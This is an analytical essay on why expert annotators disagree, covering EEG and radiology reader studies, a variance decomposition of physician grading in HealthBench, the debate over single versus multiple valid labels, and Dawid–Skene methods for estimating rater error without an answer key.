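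An earlier study by the same group, *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms* (Jing, Herlopian and colleagues, 2020), tested this idea more directly. Eight specialists judged whether each of 13,262 waveforms was a sign of epilepsy, and pairs agreed on 72.4 per cent. The researchers then built one statistical model from features such as the slope and height of the wave, with a different cut-off for each specialist. The model reproduced a median of 80 per cent of each specialist's labels, and building a separate model for each specialist did no better. Differences in strictness thus explain a good deal of the disagreement, though the model failed to reproduce about a fifth of the labels.

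Such differences can change the reference standard. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026), five to seven specialists reviewed each of 604 EEGs for a dangerous state of prolonged seizure activity. A majority found it in eight. The paper's error rates imply that one reviewer flagged a single recording, while another flagged all eight and about 83 more. When the researchers let every possible trio of reviewers vote, the number of positive cases ranged from 4 to 18. A developer who hired only three of these reviewers could not have known where in that range their trio fell. Some of the researchers worked for Ceribell, which makes the EEG device and the algorithm under test, but this matters more for their claims about the algorithm than for the spread among reviewers.

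Agreement also depends on which finding the experts are assessing. *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* reports agreement between readers of children's X-rays on two kinds of lung shadow, in two groups of patients. The ICC was 0.62 and 0.65 for alveolar opacity, but 0.00 and 0.11 for interstitial opacity. A single coefficient for "chest X-rays" would have hidden this difference.

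Researchers can sometimes trace a disagreement to one line in the guidelines. Two raters in *Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus* scored 107 of 469 EEGs differently. In a third of those, they disagreed about whether a certain rhythmic slow activity was present, and in 29 per cent about whether a pattern fluctuated. On easier questions, EEG readers can agree almost completely. Two neurophysiologists in *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery* had kappas between 0.87 and 1.00 on 64 recordings, although these came from only 16 patients, all of whom had undergone similar operations.

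Some apparent differences between experts come from their software. One of the three retina specialists marked about four times as many haemorrhages per image as either of the other two. In interviews, Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues learned that this specialist had switched on contrast enhancement more often. The drawing tool also opened with a brush 10 pixels wide, and two of the specialists rarely drew anything smaller, though they could have made the brush smaller.

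Experts also disagree with themselves, by amounts that depend on the task. In *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs* (Multusch, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), 15 readers outlined structures on 53 X-rays and did so again four weeks later. They differed more from one another than from their own earlier outlines. Breast pathologists were less consistent. Earlier research cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* found that they repeated their own diagnosis in 92 per cent of invasive cancers but only 53 per cent of atypia cases. They matched the panel on atypia almost as often, in 48 per cent of cases, so their own inconsistency, or occasion noise, may explain much of the disagreement.

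### How a model splits the variance

Statisticians compare sources of disagreement within one dataset using generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. In this framework, a score depends on both the thing being scored and the circumstances, such as who scored it, by which criterion and on what day. An analyst estimates how much variance each circumstance contributes, then uses the estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with, say, twice as many raters. The ICC is a simple application in which cases and raters are the only named sources of variance.

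The usual tool is a mixed-effects model. For labels that experts give by applying written criteria, a basic version is

label = overall mean + expert effect + criterion effect + remainder.

Suppose the label is 1 when an answer meets a criterion and 0 when it doesn't, and the overall mean is 0.76. One expert says "met" 5 percentage points more often than average, and one criterion has a pass rate 20 points below average. The model predicts 0.76 + 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.61 for that expert on that criterion. If the expert says "met", the remainder is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39.

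The model treats the expert effects as draws from a distribution centred on zero and estimates its variance. It does the same for the criteria. Using each expert's raw average instead would exaggerate the differences between experts when some have labelled only a few cases. The variance of the remainder is the variation that the named effects don't account for, so its meaning depends on which effects the analyst included.

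### Physicians' disagreements in HealthBench

The largest analysis of this kind uses HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well language models handle conversations about health. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). The physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether an answer meets it.

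To check that automated grader, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met 34 shared criteria. In the paper that introduced HealthBench, Arora and colleagues (2025) reported that physicians agreed with each other 55 to 75 per cent of the time, and with the grader at similar rates. They listed possible reasons, including ambiguous criteria and differences in specialty and risk tolerance, but did not measure how much each contributed.

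*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one model answer in one conversation, judged by one criterion. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1 per cent of cases. Physicians judged the criterion met 77.0 per cent of the time and disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases.

The physician's identity accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variance in the labels and the criterion for 15.8 per cent. Neither explained the other 81.8 per cent. Pass rates had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across physicians and about 17 points across criteria. Dropping the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

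Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for factors that might predict which cases the graders would disagree on. The criterion being graded explained 3.6 to 6.9 per cent of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method, so although some criteria are much harder to meet than others, they are not much more contentious. Criteria that call for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement. Grading within one's own specialty made no detectable difference, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded. Embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, predicted disagreement no better than chance.

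Answer quality was a better predictor. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and to split on those in between. This pattern is partly a result of how the researchers measured quality, which was by the share of physicians who passed the answer. If one of two graders passes an answer, the pass rate is 50 per cent and the graders have disagreed. A version that left out the case in question still showed the effect, but it explained only about 3 per cent of the variance.

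A separate group of physicians had already classified the uncertainty in each conversation for a subset of 8,526 cases. Some conversations were ambiguously worded or lacked information that the user could have supplied. In others, the medical answer was unsettled.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
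| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, roughly doubling the rate. True medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion rather than settling the medical question, and two doctors who are unsure about a treatment can still agree that an answer was right to express doubt. But if the user hasn't given their age or symptoms, each grader may imagine a different patient.

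The reported comparison does not hold the criterion constant, and conversations with missing context may have been graded on different criteria, such as whether the answer asked a follow-up question. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement of any group in the dataset, at 30.0 per cent, so some of the effect may come from the criteria rather than the missing context. An experiment that supplied the missing details and had physicians grade again would separate the two effects.

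Even this predictor explained only 3.4 per cent of the variance in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural, but the data don't quite support that. With two graders, each case yields a single observation, split or no split, and even a case that divides the profession in half will split a random pair only half the time. By my calculation, a perfect measure of how contentious each case is could explain at most about 35 per cent of the variance in splits at this disagreement rate. The predictor's 3.4 per cent is still small, but it should be compared with 35 per cent rather than 100.

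### How much of the remainder is noise?

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8 per cent remainder as pattern noise plus occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the case being judged. Physicians often agree on which answers meet a criterion and which don't. The labels are supposed to record those agreed differences, but the model includes them in the remainder.

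If the physicians had agreed on every case, the criteria would still differ in difficulty and the answers in quality. If the criterion accounted for the same 15.8 per cent of the variance, none of the remaining 84.2 per cent would come from disagreement.

The published totals allow a rough correction. What follows is the present author's own approximation and does not appear in the paper. It treats every case as having two graders and every physician as having the same pass rate. Two physicians who each said "met" 77 per cent of the time at random would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646 of cases. The real physicians agreed on 0.775. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore

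(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36.

If the remainder were all noise, physicians could agree only on how difficult the criteria were, and their agreement would be nearer 0.16. The actual figure of 0.36 is higher but still low. When one physician judged a criterion unmet, a second would have agreed only about half the time.

The same totals give an estimate of the missing term. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs disagree, or about 0.113 here. Disagreement therefore makes up about 62 per cent of the paper's total variance of 0.181. Differences in physicians' overall strictness account for 2.4 percentage points of that, leaving about 60.

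| Source of label variance | Published model | With a rough term for the case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's overall strictness | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Differences between answers that physicians agree on | In the remainder | About 22% |
| Disagreement over particular cases | In the remainder | About 60% |
| Remainder | 81.8% | None left |

About a quarter of the published remainder is thus signal. The share may be higher, since Borgohain and Mariathas mention that adding a term for how each physician treats each criterion halves the criterion's share of the variance and leaves the remainder unchanged. With that term, roughly 8 per cent of the variance comes from physicians applying the same criterion with different strictness, disagreement over particular cases falls to about 52 per cent, and the agreed differences rise to about 30 per cent. The paper's broader conclusion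 holds either way, because disagreement over particular cases is still the largest component.

The 2.4 per cent for physicians is compatible with the EEG studies, where strictness explained so much, because a small share of label variance can produce a lot of disagreement. Suppose two physicians grade 100 answers, and one passes the best 80 while the other passes the best 60. All 20 of their disagreements come from the second physician's higher bar. Yet physician identity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variance in their 200 labels, because most of the variance comes from the answers. In a model like the one for HealthBench, much of the effect of strictness would end up in the remainder, since a stricter grader changes only the labels of borderline cases. The low figure shows that physicians' average pass rates were similar, but it doesn't rule out that differences in strictness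 caused much of their disagreement.

### What a team can learn from the split

Splitting the variance by source is most useful for deciding how to spend a labelling budget. If much of the variance comes from differences between experts, as it did among the three psychiatrists who scored chatbot answers, the team should check who labelled what before it looks at the cases. In HealthBench, removing a few unusual graders would achieve almost nothing, and the money would probably be better spent on more opinions per case or more complete conversations.

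The estimates can also be used to work out how many physicians a team would need to label each case. If the agreement of 0.36 is treated as the reliability of one physician's label, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.53 for the average of two physicians' labels, the number most HealthBench cases have. Reaching 0.75 would take six physicians. These figures are again the present author's approximations.

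Like the agreement coefficients, a variance split cannot reveal shared bias. It also cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise unless some experts judge the same cases twice, and no HealthBench physician did. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20 to 40 per cent of the remainder, based on the pathologists who repeated only 53 per cent of their atypia diagnoses. That figure is a guess carried over from a different task, and the remainder isn't all noise.

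The team could replace the guess with an estimate by asking physicians to label a few cases a second time. Half the rate at which they change their answers is an estimate of the variance due to occasion noise. If they changed 10 per cent of their answers, occasion noise would account for 0.05 of the 0.113 variance due to disagreement, or about 44 per cent. Averaging over more physicians reduces both kinds of noise in the same proportion, so the team would need the same number of opinions per case whatever the result. But the retest would help show whether a dissenting label is worth keeping as a separate opinion, since a physician who gives the same unusual answer twice may have a reason for it, while one who changes it the next week probably doesn't.

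## When is disagreement a mistake, and when is it a difference of professional view?

A physician who gives the same unusual answer twice may be applying a considered standard or repeating a bad habit. Some researchers hold that every case has one right label, which experts miss by varying amounts. Others hold that competent experts can have different, defensible standards, so two conflicting labels may both be right. A developer who takes the first view will try to outvote or average away the unusual label, which loses information if the second view is right.

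### The argument for one right answer

Measurement theory, the branch of statistics behind psychological tests and surveys, treats an observation as a true value plus error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply this idea to labels. In their model, the label that annotator *i* gives to case *j* on occasion *t* is

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true answer, β_j is the difficulty of the case, ρ_i corresponds to level noise and σ_ijt to occasion noise. With yes-or-no labels, the sum determines the probability that the annotator labels the case correctly.

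This model is attractive because μ_j does not depend on the annotator, *i*. All the annotators are trying to measure the same thing, so a developer can say that one is more accurate than another, and a trained model's test score has a definite meaning. If two clinics instead use "severe" for different degrees of illness and a developer pools their labels, the trained model learns a mixture that neither clinic uses. Before combining raters' scores, measurement theorists test the assumption that the scores reflect the same underlying trait.

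Clinical outcomes give this position its best support. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance. Researchers could establish this only because they knew what later happened to the patients. If two psychiatrists consistently rate the same patients' risk differently, a long enough record of outcomes will show whose ratings predict better, however sincerely each holds their view.

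Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, object that developers treat an expert as an oracle who is always right or a sensor that records facts neutrally. They point out that doctors disagree with one another and with themselves. This is a good argument against trusting a single expert, but it doesn't show that there is more than one right answer, since the disagreement could come from mistakes.

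### The argument for several defensible answers

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked medical experts and paid online workers to identify the relation between two medical terms in a sentence. One sentence said that gadolinium agents, used in patients with severe kidney failure, "show signs of" a fibrotic disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". Both readings are reasonable, and most experts could not tell which of these relations a sentence expressed. The medical experts agreed with one another on only 30 per cent of sentences.

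People usually respond to such disagreement by writing more detailed guidelines. Aroyo and Welty found that this removed disagreement without improving the labels, because it made annotators choose answers they didn't believe. Under one set of guidelines, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the nation's capital counted as evidence that she was located there.

Aroyo and Welty claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", but their own methods don't support this. They report accuracy scores for the experts (0.79) and the online workers (0.81), which require some standard of correctness. They label a worker who consistently agrees with nobody as low quality. They also describe a mistake that experts were especially likely to make. One sentence was about the physician who first identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The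 experts answered that it expressed a causal relation because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease, but that information wasn't in the sentence.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" for differences between plausible answers and reserves "error" for things like slips of attention. She argues that it is sensible to assume one correct answer when the question is whether a photograph contains a bird, but often not when it is whether a comment is toxic. An earlier study she cites found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of a language dataset. Plank considers how to tell errors from hard cases an open problem.

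*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to medicine. It places tasks on a spectrum from near-universal agreement to widely varying judgements, and cites a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. But a low kappa can't show why pathologists disagree, since poor slides or poor training would also lower it. The paper also distinguishes a weak and a strong version of its approach. In the weak version, a developer collects several opinions and then reduces them to one label, which is compatible with believing in a single truth. In the strong version, the developer keeps every label through training and testing.

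Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, explains how experts can hold different but defensible standards. A diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer, depends partly on whether plasma cells make up at least 10 per cent of the bone marrow. Plasma cells range continuously from normal to highly abnormal, and haematologists learn where to draw the line from their teachers and colleagues rather than from a complete written rule. Gitau argues that when two haematologists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong.

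This is persuasive for a single cell but less so for a patient. Doctors count the cells to help decide whether someone has a disease that needs demanding treatment. Following patients over time could in principle show that one way of counting is better at identifying those who do.

Some of the disagreement is about which categories to use. Högberg and colleagues describe a project that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, with 74 per cent accuracy. When the researchers merged the types into five, accuracy rose to 92 per cent. Which set is better depends on what mission planners need to know. Once they have chosen, though, a given patch of ground may well have one right label.

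Högberg and colleagues also discuss a widely used dataset of mushrooms labelled "edible" or "poisonous". Its creators labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. That rule is sensible for foragers, but someone who takes "poisonous" to mean that a mushroom is toxic will be wrong about any of the unknown mushrooms that are edible.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers and argues that statistical methods often treat legitimate differences as errors. Many of its examples concern hate speech and personal safety, where the label should partly capture the annotator's own experience. A radiologist's experience matters too, but mainly because it helps them find out what is in the patient's lung.

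Chew and colleagues express the many-views position by adding one term to their model. Each annotator has their own true answer for each case, μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where μ_j is the shared interpretation and δ_ij is the annotator's stable departure from it. An annotator can still make errors by failing to give the answer their own standard requires.

Statistically, δ_ij is hard to tell apart from pattern noise. Splitting the variance can show how large these departures are, but not whether they are justified.

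### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

Jafari and colleagues tried to find out whether disagreements were mistakes or differences of professional view by interviewing the three psychiatrists who had scored their 360 chatbot answers. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the answers, responding to prompts that varied in how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. Before scoring, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rubric, discussing what each score meant and practising on spare answers. Each then scored alone, without knowing which model had written an answer.

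The table gives each psychiatrist's average score and the reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores, ICC(2,1).

| Factor | A | B | C | ICC(2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
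| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

All eight reliabilities are poor by any of the usual scales. Psychiatrist C gave 92 per cent of the answers a 2 for boundaries.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations, where their scores differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.602 points. Answers that might support suicidal thoughts came next, at 0.598, and those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) came last, at 0.461. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

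Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a paradox in which experts agree least where the stakes are highest. A more mundane explanation may be that nearly all the ADHD answers were harmless, so all three psychiatrists scored them near the top of the harm scales, where there is little room to disagree.

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed an answer that avoided active harm, even if it did little else for the user. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat. C stressed cultural context and how little information a chatbot has about the user.

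They also had different rules for boundaries. C gave a high score only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled rather than measurement error, and that the average score represents nobody's clinical judgement.

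### Do the scores support three schools of thought?

Part of the argument depends on whether a higher score on the harm scales means more harm or less, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In discussing C's scores, Jafari and colleagues write that a higher score means more potential harm. They infer that C saw the answers as more dangerous and less helpful than the other raters did, which would fit C being more demanding in general.

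The rubric in the paper's appendix instead gives safer answers higher scores. A severity score of 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. A likelihood score of 5 means the answer contains nothing harmful or clearly discourages harmful action. The methods section also describes 1 as the worst score and 5 as the best, and the psychiatrists saw the full descriptions beside each answer.

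C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 therefore mean that C rated the answers as safer than the other two raters did. If C had used the scales backwards, these averages would mean that C thought nearly every answer was almost certain to lead to catastrophe, which is hard to believe.

C was not a harsh marker in general either. C's average over the six factors other than boundaries and empathy was 4.01, compared with 3.82 for B. C may still have a coherent view, though not the one Jafari and colleagues describe. C may have thought the answers were safe but impersonal and unclear about what the user was talking to.

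The rubric may partly explain the dispute over boundaries. An answer scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and 4 if it clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care when needed. Many answers could fall between these descriptions because they recommend professional care without overstepping but never mention that the writer is an AI. C apparently gave priority to the missing disclaimer and A to the recommendation. Scoring the disclaimer and the referral on separate scales would show how much the two psychiatrists still disagreed when answering the same question.

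The negative alpha for boundaries is weak evidence of rival philosophies, because it mainly reflects a constant offset. The gaps between the three averages probably account for more than half of the variance in the boundaries scores, and C gave a reason for these gaps when interviewed.

The correlations between factors have a similar problem. Jafari and colleagues infer that the psychiatrists had different ideas of how the factors relate, because scores for empathy and boundaries were almost uncorrelated for C (0.051) but closely correlated for B (0.901). But C's boundaries scores hardly varied, so they could not have correlated strongly with many other scores.

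Three raters are too few to distinguish a school of thought from a personal habit. Only one rater represents each outlook, and the three also differ in specialty and experience. A is a child and adolescent psychiatrist with four years of clinical experience, B treats adults and has thirteen years, and C treats both groups and has eight. To show that C's scores reflect a culturally oriented school of psychiatry, researchers would need several psychiatrists of that school who agreed more closely with one another than with psychiatrists outside it.

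After the scoring, interviewers asked the psychiatrists why their ratings had differed. Most people can give a sensible reason for something they have already done, whether or not it was their reason at the time. No psychiatrist scored the same answer twice, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement was occasion noise.

Jafari and colleagues acknowledge the small panel and the lack of repeat scores, and call their study an existence proof that needs replication. The study shows that a short calibration session can leave three qualified psychiatrists far apart. The contrasting rules for boundaries are good evidence that at least one of the differences was deliberate. But three people's scores can't establish the broader claim that the disagreement as a whole comes from competing clinical philosophies.

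### Asking annotators to judge one another's labels

Chew and colleagues propose a more direct test. Annotators label the same items, then judge whether each other's labels are acceptable. If they all share one standard, acceptance should depend mainly on the item, because some items confuse everyone. If they hold different standards, acceptance should depend more on who wrote the label and who is judging it, so some pairs of annotators should regularly accept each other's labels while other pairs reject them.

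The model for this is

log-odds of acceptance = overall level + labeller effect + judge effect + item effect + pair effect

or, for judge *k* and labeller *i* on item *j*,

logit P(V_kij = 1) = α + l_i + g_k + t_j + p_ik

V is 1 if the judge accepts the label and 0 if not. The labeller effect measures how acceptable a labeller's work is to judges in general, and the judge effect measures how lenient a judge is in general. The pair effect measures any further tendency of one judge to accept one labeller's work. The analyst compares the variances of the four effects. Under Chew and colleagues' rule, an item variance far above the other three points to one shared truth, while labeller and pair variances far above the item variance point to individual truths.

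Weber-Genzel and colleagues published a dataset called VariErr in 2024. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They also explained each label in writing. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, without knowing who had written them.

| Source | Variance | Share of the four |
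|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Pair of labeller and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 1% |

A typical judge accepted about 90 per cent of labels. By the model's estimates, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 77 per cent, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept about 97 per cent. Shifting the pair effect by one standard deviation in either direction would change acceptance less, to about 86 or 94 per cent.

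Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits individual truths better than a single truth, but the result is unclear by their own rule. The labeller and pair variances total 0.25, well below the item variance of 0.94. The item variance doesn't dominate either, because the judge variance is larger.

Their discussion also treats large judge variance as a possible sign of individual standards. It may be, but a judge who rejects more of everyone's labels may simply demand better explanations, and that difference would be level noise in the judging.

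The pair variance is the most specific evidence of different standards, but the estimate may be too high. In four of the 16 pairs, annotators judged their own labels. If people accept their own reasoning more readily than other people's, these pairs raise the variance even when no two annotators share an outlook. Chew and colleagues also warn that two annotators may accept each other's labels because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, and they describe the diagnostic as evidence for different views rather than proof.

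Chew and colleagues also found that annotators were more likely to depart from the consensus on ambiguous items, but less likely to reject their own labels there. They take this to mean that annotators found their own answers coherent even when others disagreed. However, the finding follows partly from how they define ambiguity, since they call an item ambiguous if the annotators accepted more than one label for it. An annotator who gives an unusual label and later stands by it therefore makes the item ambiguous, while one who withdraws it may not.

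The variance between judges is also very uncertain because there are only four of them. Even if each judge's leniency were measured perfectly, a 95 per cent interval for that variance would run from below 1 to above 15, so it could easily be smaller than the item variance. The task is about the logic of everyday sentences, so the result is weak evidence about doctors or lawyers. The design would suit those professions well, though. If psychiatrist C read A's reason for giving a 4 and accepted it as reasonable, that would be much better evidence of two legitimate standards than any agreement coefficient.

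### Signs that tell a mistake from a view

A developer who finds an unusual label can ask the expert to judge the case again, ask for the reason, and look for an outcome that could settle the matter.

| Origin of the label | Same expert, later | Reason | Outcome or further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually changes the label | None, or the expert withdraws the label | Contradicts the label, if available |
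| Stable mistake | Repeats it | Rests on a false belief | Contradicts the label, if available |
| Unclear question | Repeats it, or wavers between readings | Rests on a different reading of the question | Little help until the question is clear |
| Different professional standard | Repeats it | A rule that informed colleagues find reasonable | Leaves the disagreement in place |

Having experts judge the same items again mainly identifies slips. The typical VariErr annotator rejected about 7 per cent of their own labels two months later, and those labels are unlikely to reflect a minority view. The breast pathologists repeated only about half of their own atypia diagnoses, so rival schools of thought can't fully explain why they disagreed with each other. But consistent labels can still be wrong, since a specialist who mistakes dust on a camera lens for a lesion may do so every time.

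Reasons are more useful if experts write them down while labelling, before they know that anyone disagrees. A good reason should also predict the expert's other scores. C's rule for boundaries implies that the few answers C scored well are those in which the chatbot identified itself as an AI. Jafari and colleagues don't report checking this, but they have released the answers and scores, so someone else could. If the rule failed to predict C's scores, it would look more like an explanation C came up with after scoring.

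Some of the reasons experts give for their labels reveal a mistake. The experts who labelled the haemophilia sentence could have defended their medical claim well, but their defence would have shown that they were answering a different question from the one they were asked.

An outcome can settle a dispute about facts, though often slowly and imperfectly. Doctors treat patients they consider high-risk, and successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. For chatbot answers, one of the psychiatrists remarked that there is "no blood test for a good response". The effect on the user may appear months later, if anyone records it.

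Parts of the dispute over boundaries can still be tested. A trial could randomly add an explicit disclaimer to some answers and measure how many users sought professional help, how many came to rely on the chatbot and how many left. If disclaimers made no difference to any of these, C's rule would lose much of its practical justification. If they reduced over-reliance but also drove away people who had no other source of help, A and C could accept the same results and still score the answers differently, because they would weigh those two harms differently. A developer would then have to choose between their standards or train on both, and collecting more labels would not settle which standard was right.

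## How can bias be found when there is no answer key?

A developer who doesn't know the right answers can still estimate how accurate each expert is, as long as several experts have labelled the same cases. The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which was concerned with errors in patients' records. It relies on the pattern of agreement between experts and on some strong assumptions. When those assumptions hold, it can show that a lone dissenter is probably right and the majority wrong. But if most of the panel shares an error, the method tends to treat the dissenter as mistaken, and correcting this takes evidence from outside the panel.

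### Estimating the answers and the experts together

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every case has one true class that nobody observes, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Each expert has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely that expert is to use each label on cases of each true class. With yes-or-no labels, two numbers describe the whole matrix: sensitivity, the chance that the expert says yes when the truth is yes, and specificity, the chance that the expert says no when the truth is no. The model also includes the prevalence of each class, which is its share of cases.

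A developer who knew the true classes could fill in the matrices by counting. One who knew the matrices could work out the probable class of each case with Bayes' rule. Since the developer knows neither, the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Start with a rough guess at each answer, such as the share of experts who said yes.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth, and estimate the prevalence and each expert's matrix from them.
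3. Use the prevalence and the matrices to recalculate the probability of each class for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure", though it can be quick with a good starting point. Walter and Irwig started from the majority opinion in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (1988) and needed only three rounds.

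Step 3 uses this formula, given by Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*:

P(class k | labels) = π_k × Π_j θ_j(k, y_j) / Σ_m [π_m × Π_j θ_j(m, y_j)]

Here π_k is the prevalence of class k, and θ_j(k, y_j) is the probability that expert j gives the label y_j to a case of class k. The numerator is the prevalence multiplied by one such probability for each expert. The denominator is the sum of this product over all classes, which makes the probabilities sum to 1.

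### A case in which the majority is probably wrong

Suppose 20 per cent of cases are positive. Experts A and B each have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8, while C has 0.95 for both. On one case, A and B say yes and C says no.

| | If the truth is yes | If the truth is no |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A says yes | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B says yes | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C says no | 0.05 | 0.95 |
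| Product | 0.0049 | 0.0304 |

The probability of yes is 0.0049 / (0.0049 + 0.0304), or about 0.14. A majority vote would have recorded a yes.

In the next round, the case counts as 0.14 of a positive and 0.86 of a negative, so it adds 0.14 to A's and B's tallies of correct detections and 0.86 to their tallies of false alarms. To get A's new sensitivity, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of yes for the cases A labelled yes, then divides by the sum of the probabilities of yes for all the cases A labelled.

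The algorithm could discover C's accuracy from how often the experts agree, without any right answers. With these error rates, A and B would agree with each other on 66 per cent of cases, but each would agree with C on about 75 per cent. If all three are trying to identify the same truth and their mistakes are unrelated, the expert whom the other two agree with most is probably the most accurate.

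Finding bias without an answer key takes at least three experts. With yes-or-no labels from two experts, there are four possible combinations of answers. Their frequencies must add up to 1, so the data provide only three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates for each expert). With three experts, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. Walter and Irwig consider three to five experts a reasonable compromise because computation grows quickly with the size of the panel, though this reason is weaker now than it was in 1988.

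### Results from real panels

Walter and Irwig applied the method to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently judged whether each film showed thickening of the lining around the lungs. At least two of them saw it in 76 films, or 4.5 per cent, and the model's estimate of the true prevalence was 5.4 per cent. Readers 1 and 3 had similar estimated error rates. Reader 2 had a higher rate of false alarms (3.5 per cent, against about 1 per cent for the others) and seemed to miss more cases.

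The differences matter for films on which one reader disagreed with all the others. Based on the published estimates, a film that only reader 1 called positive has about a 27 per cent chance of being a true positive, compared with about 6 per cent for a film that only reader 2 called positive. A majority vote would treat the two films the same.

The estimates of missed cases are much less certain. Reader 2's estimated miss rate was 36 per cent with a standard error of 17 points, and reader 1's was 24 per cent with a standard error of 11. So few men had the condition that the data can't reliably show which reader had the higher miss rate.

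In Dawid and Skene's own example, five anaesthetists used a standard form to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One rated every patient three times, several weeks apart, and the others rated each patient once. Pullin and colleagues reanalysed these ratings with their software package, *rater*. They estimated that all five anaesthetists were fairly accurate and that most errors were off by one point. For patients whose true category was 1, the anaesthetist with repeated ratings had an estimated 86 per cent chance of giving a 1 and a 10 per cent chance of giving a 2.

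For 40 of the 45 patients, the model assigned nearly all the probability to one category. Among the patients whose results Pullin and colleagues print, the clearest exception was Patient 3, with a 60 per cent probability of category 2 and 40 per cent of category 1. A developer could keep that split as a soft label, a distribution over the possible answers, instead of recording only category 2.

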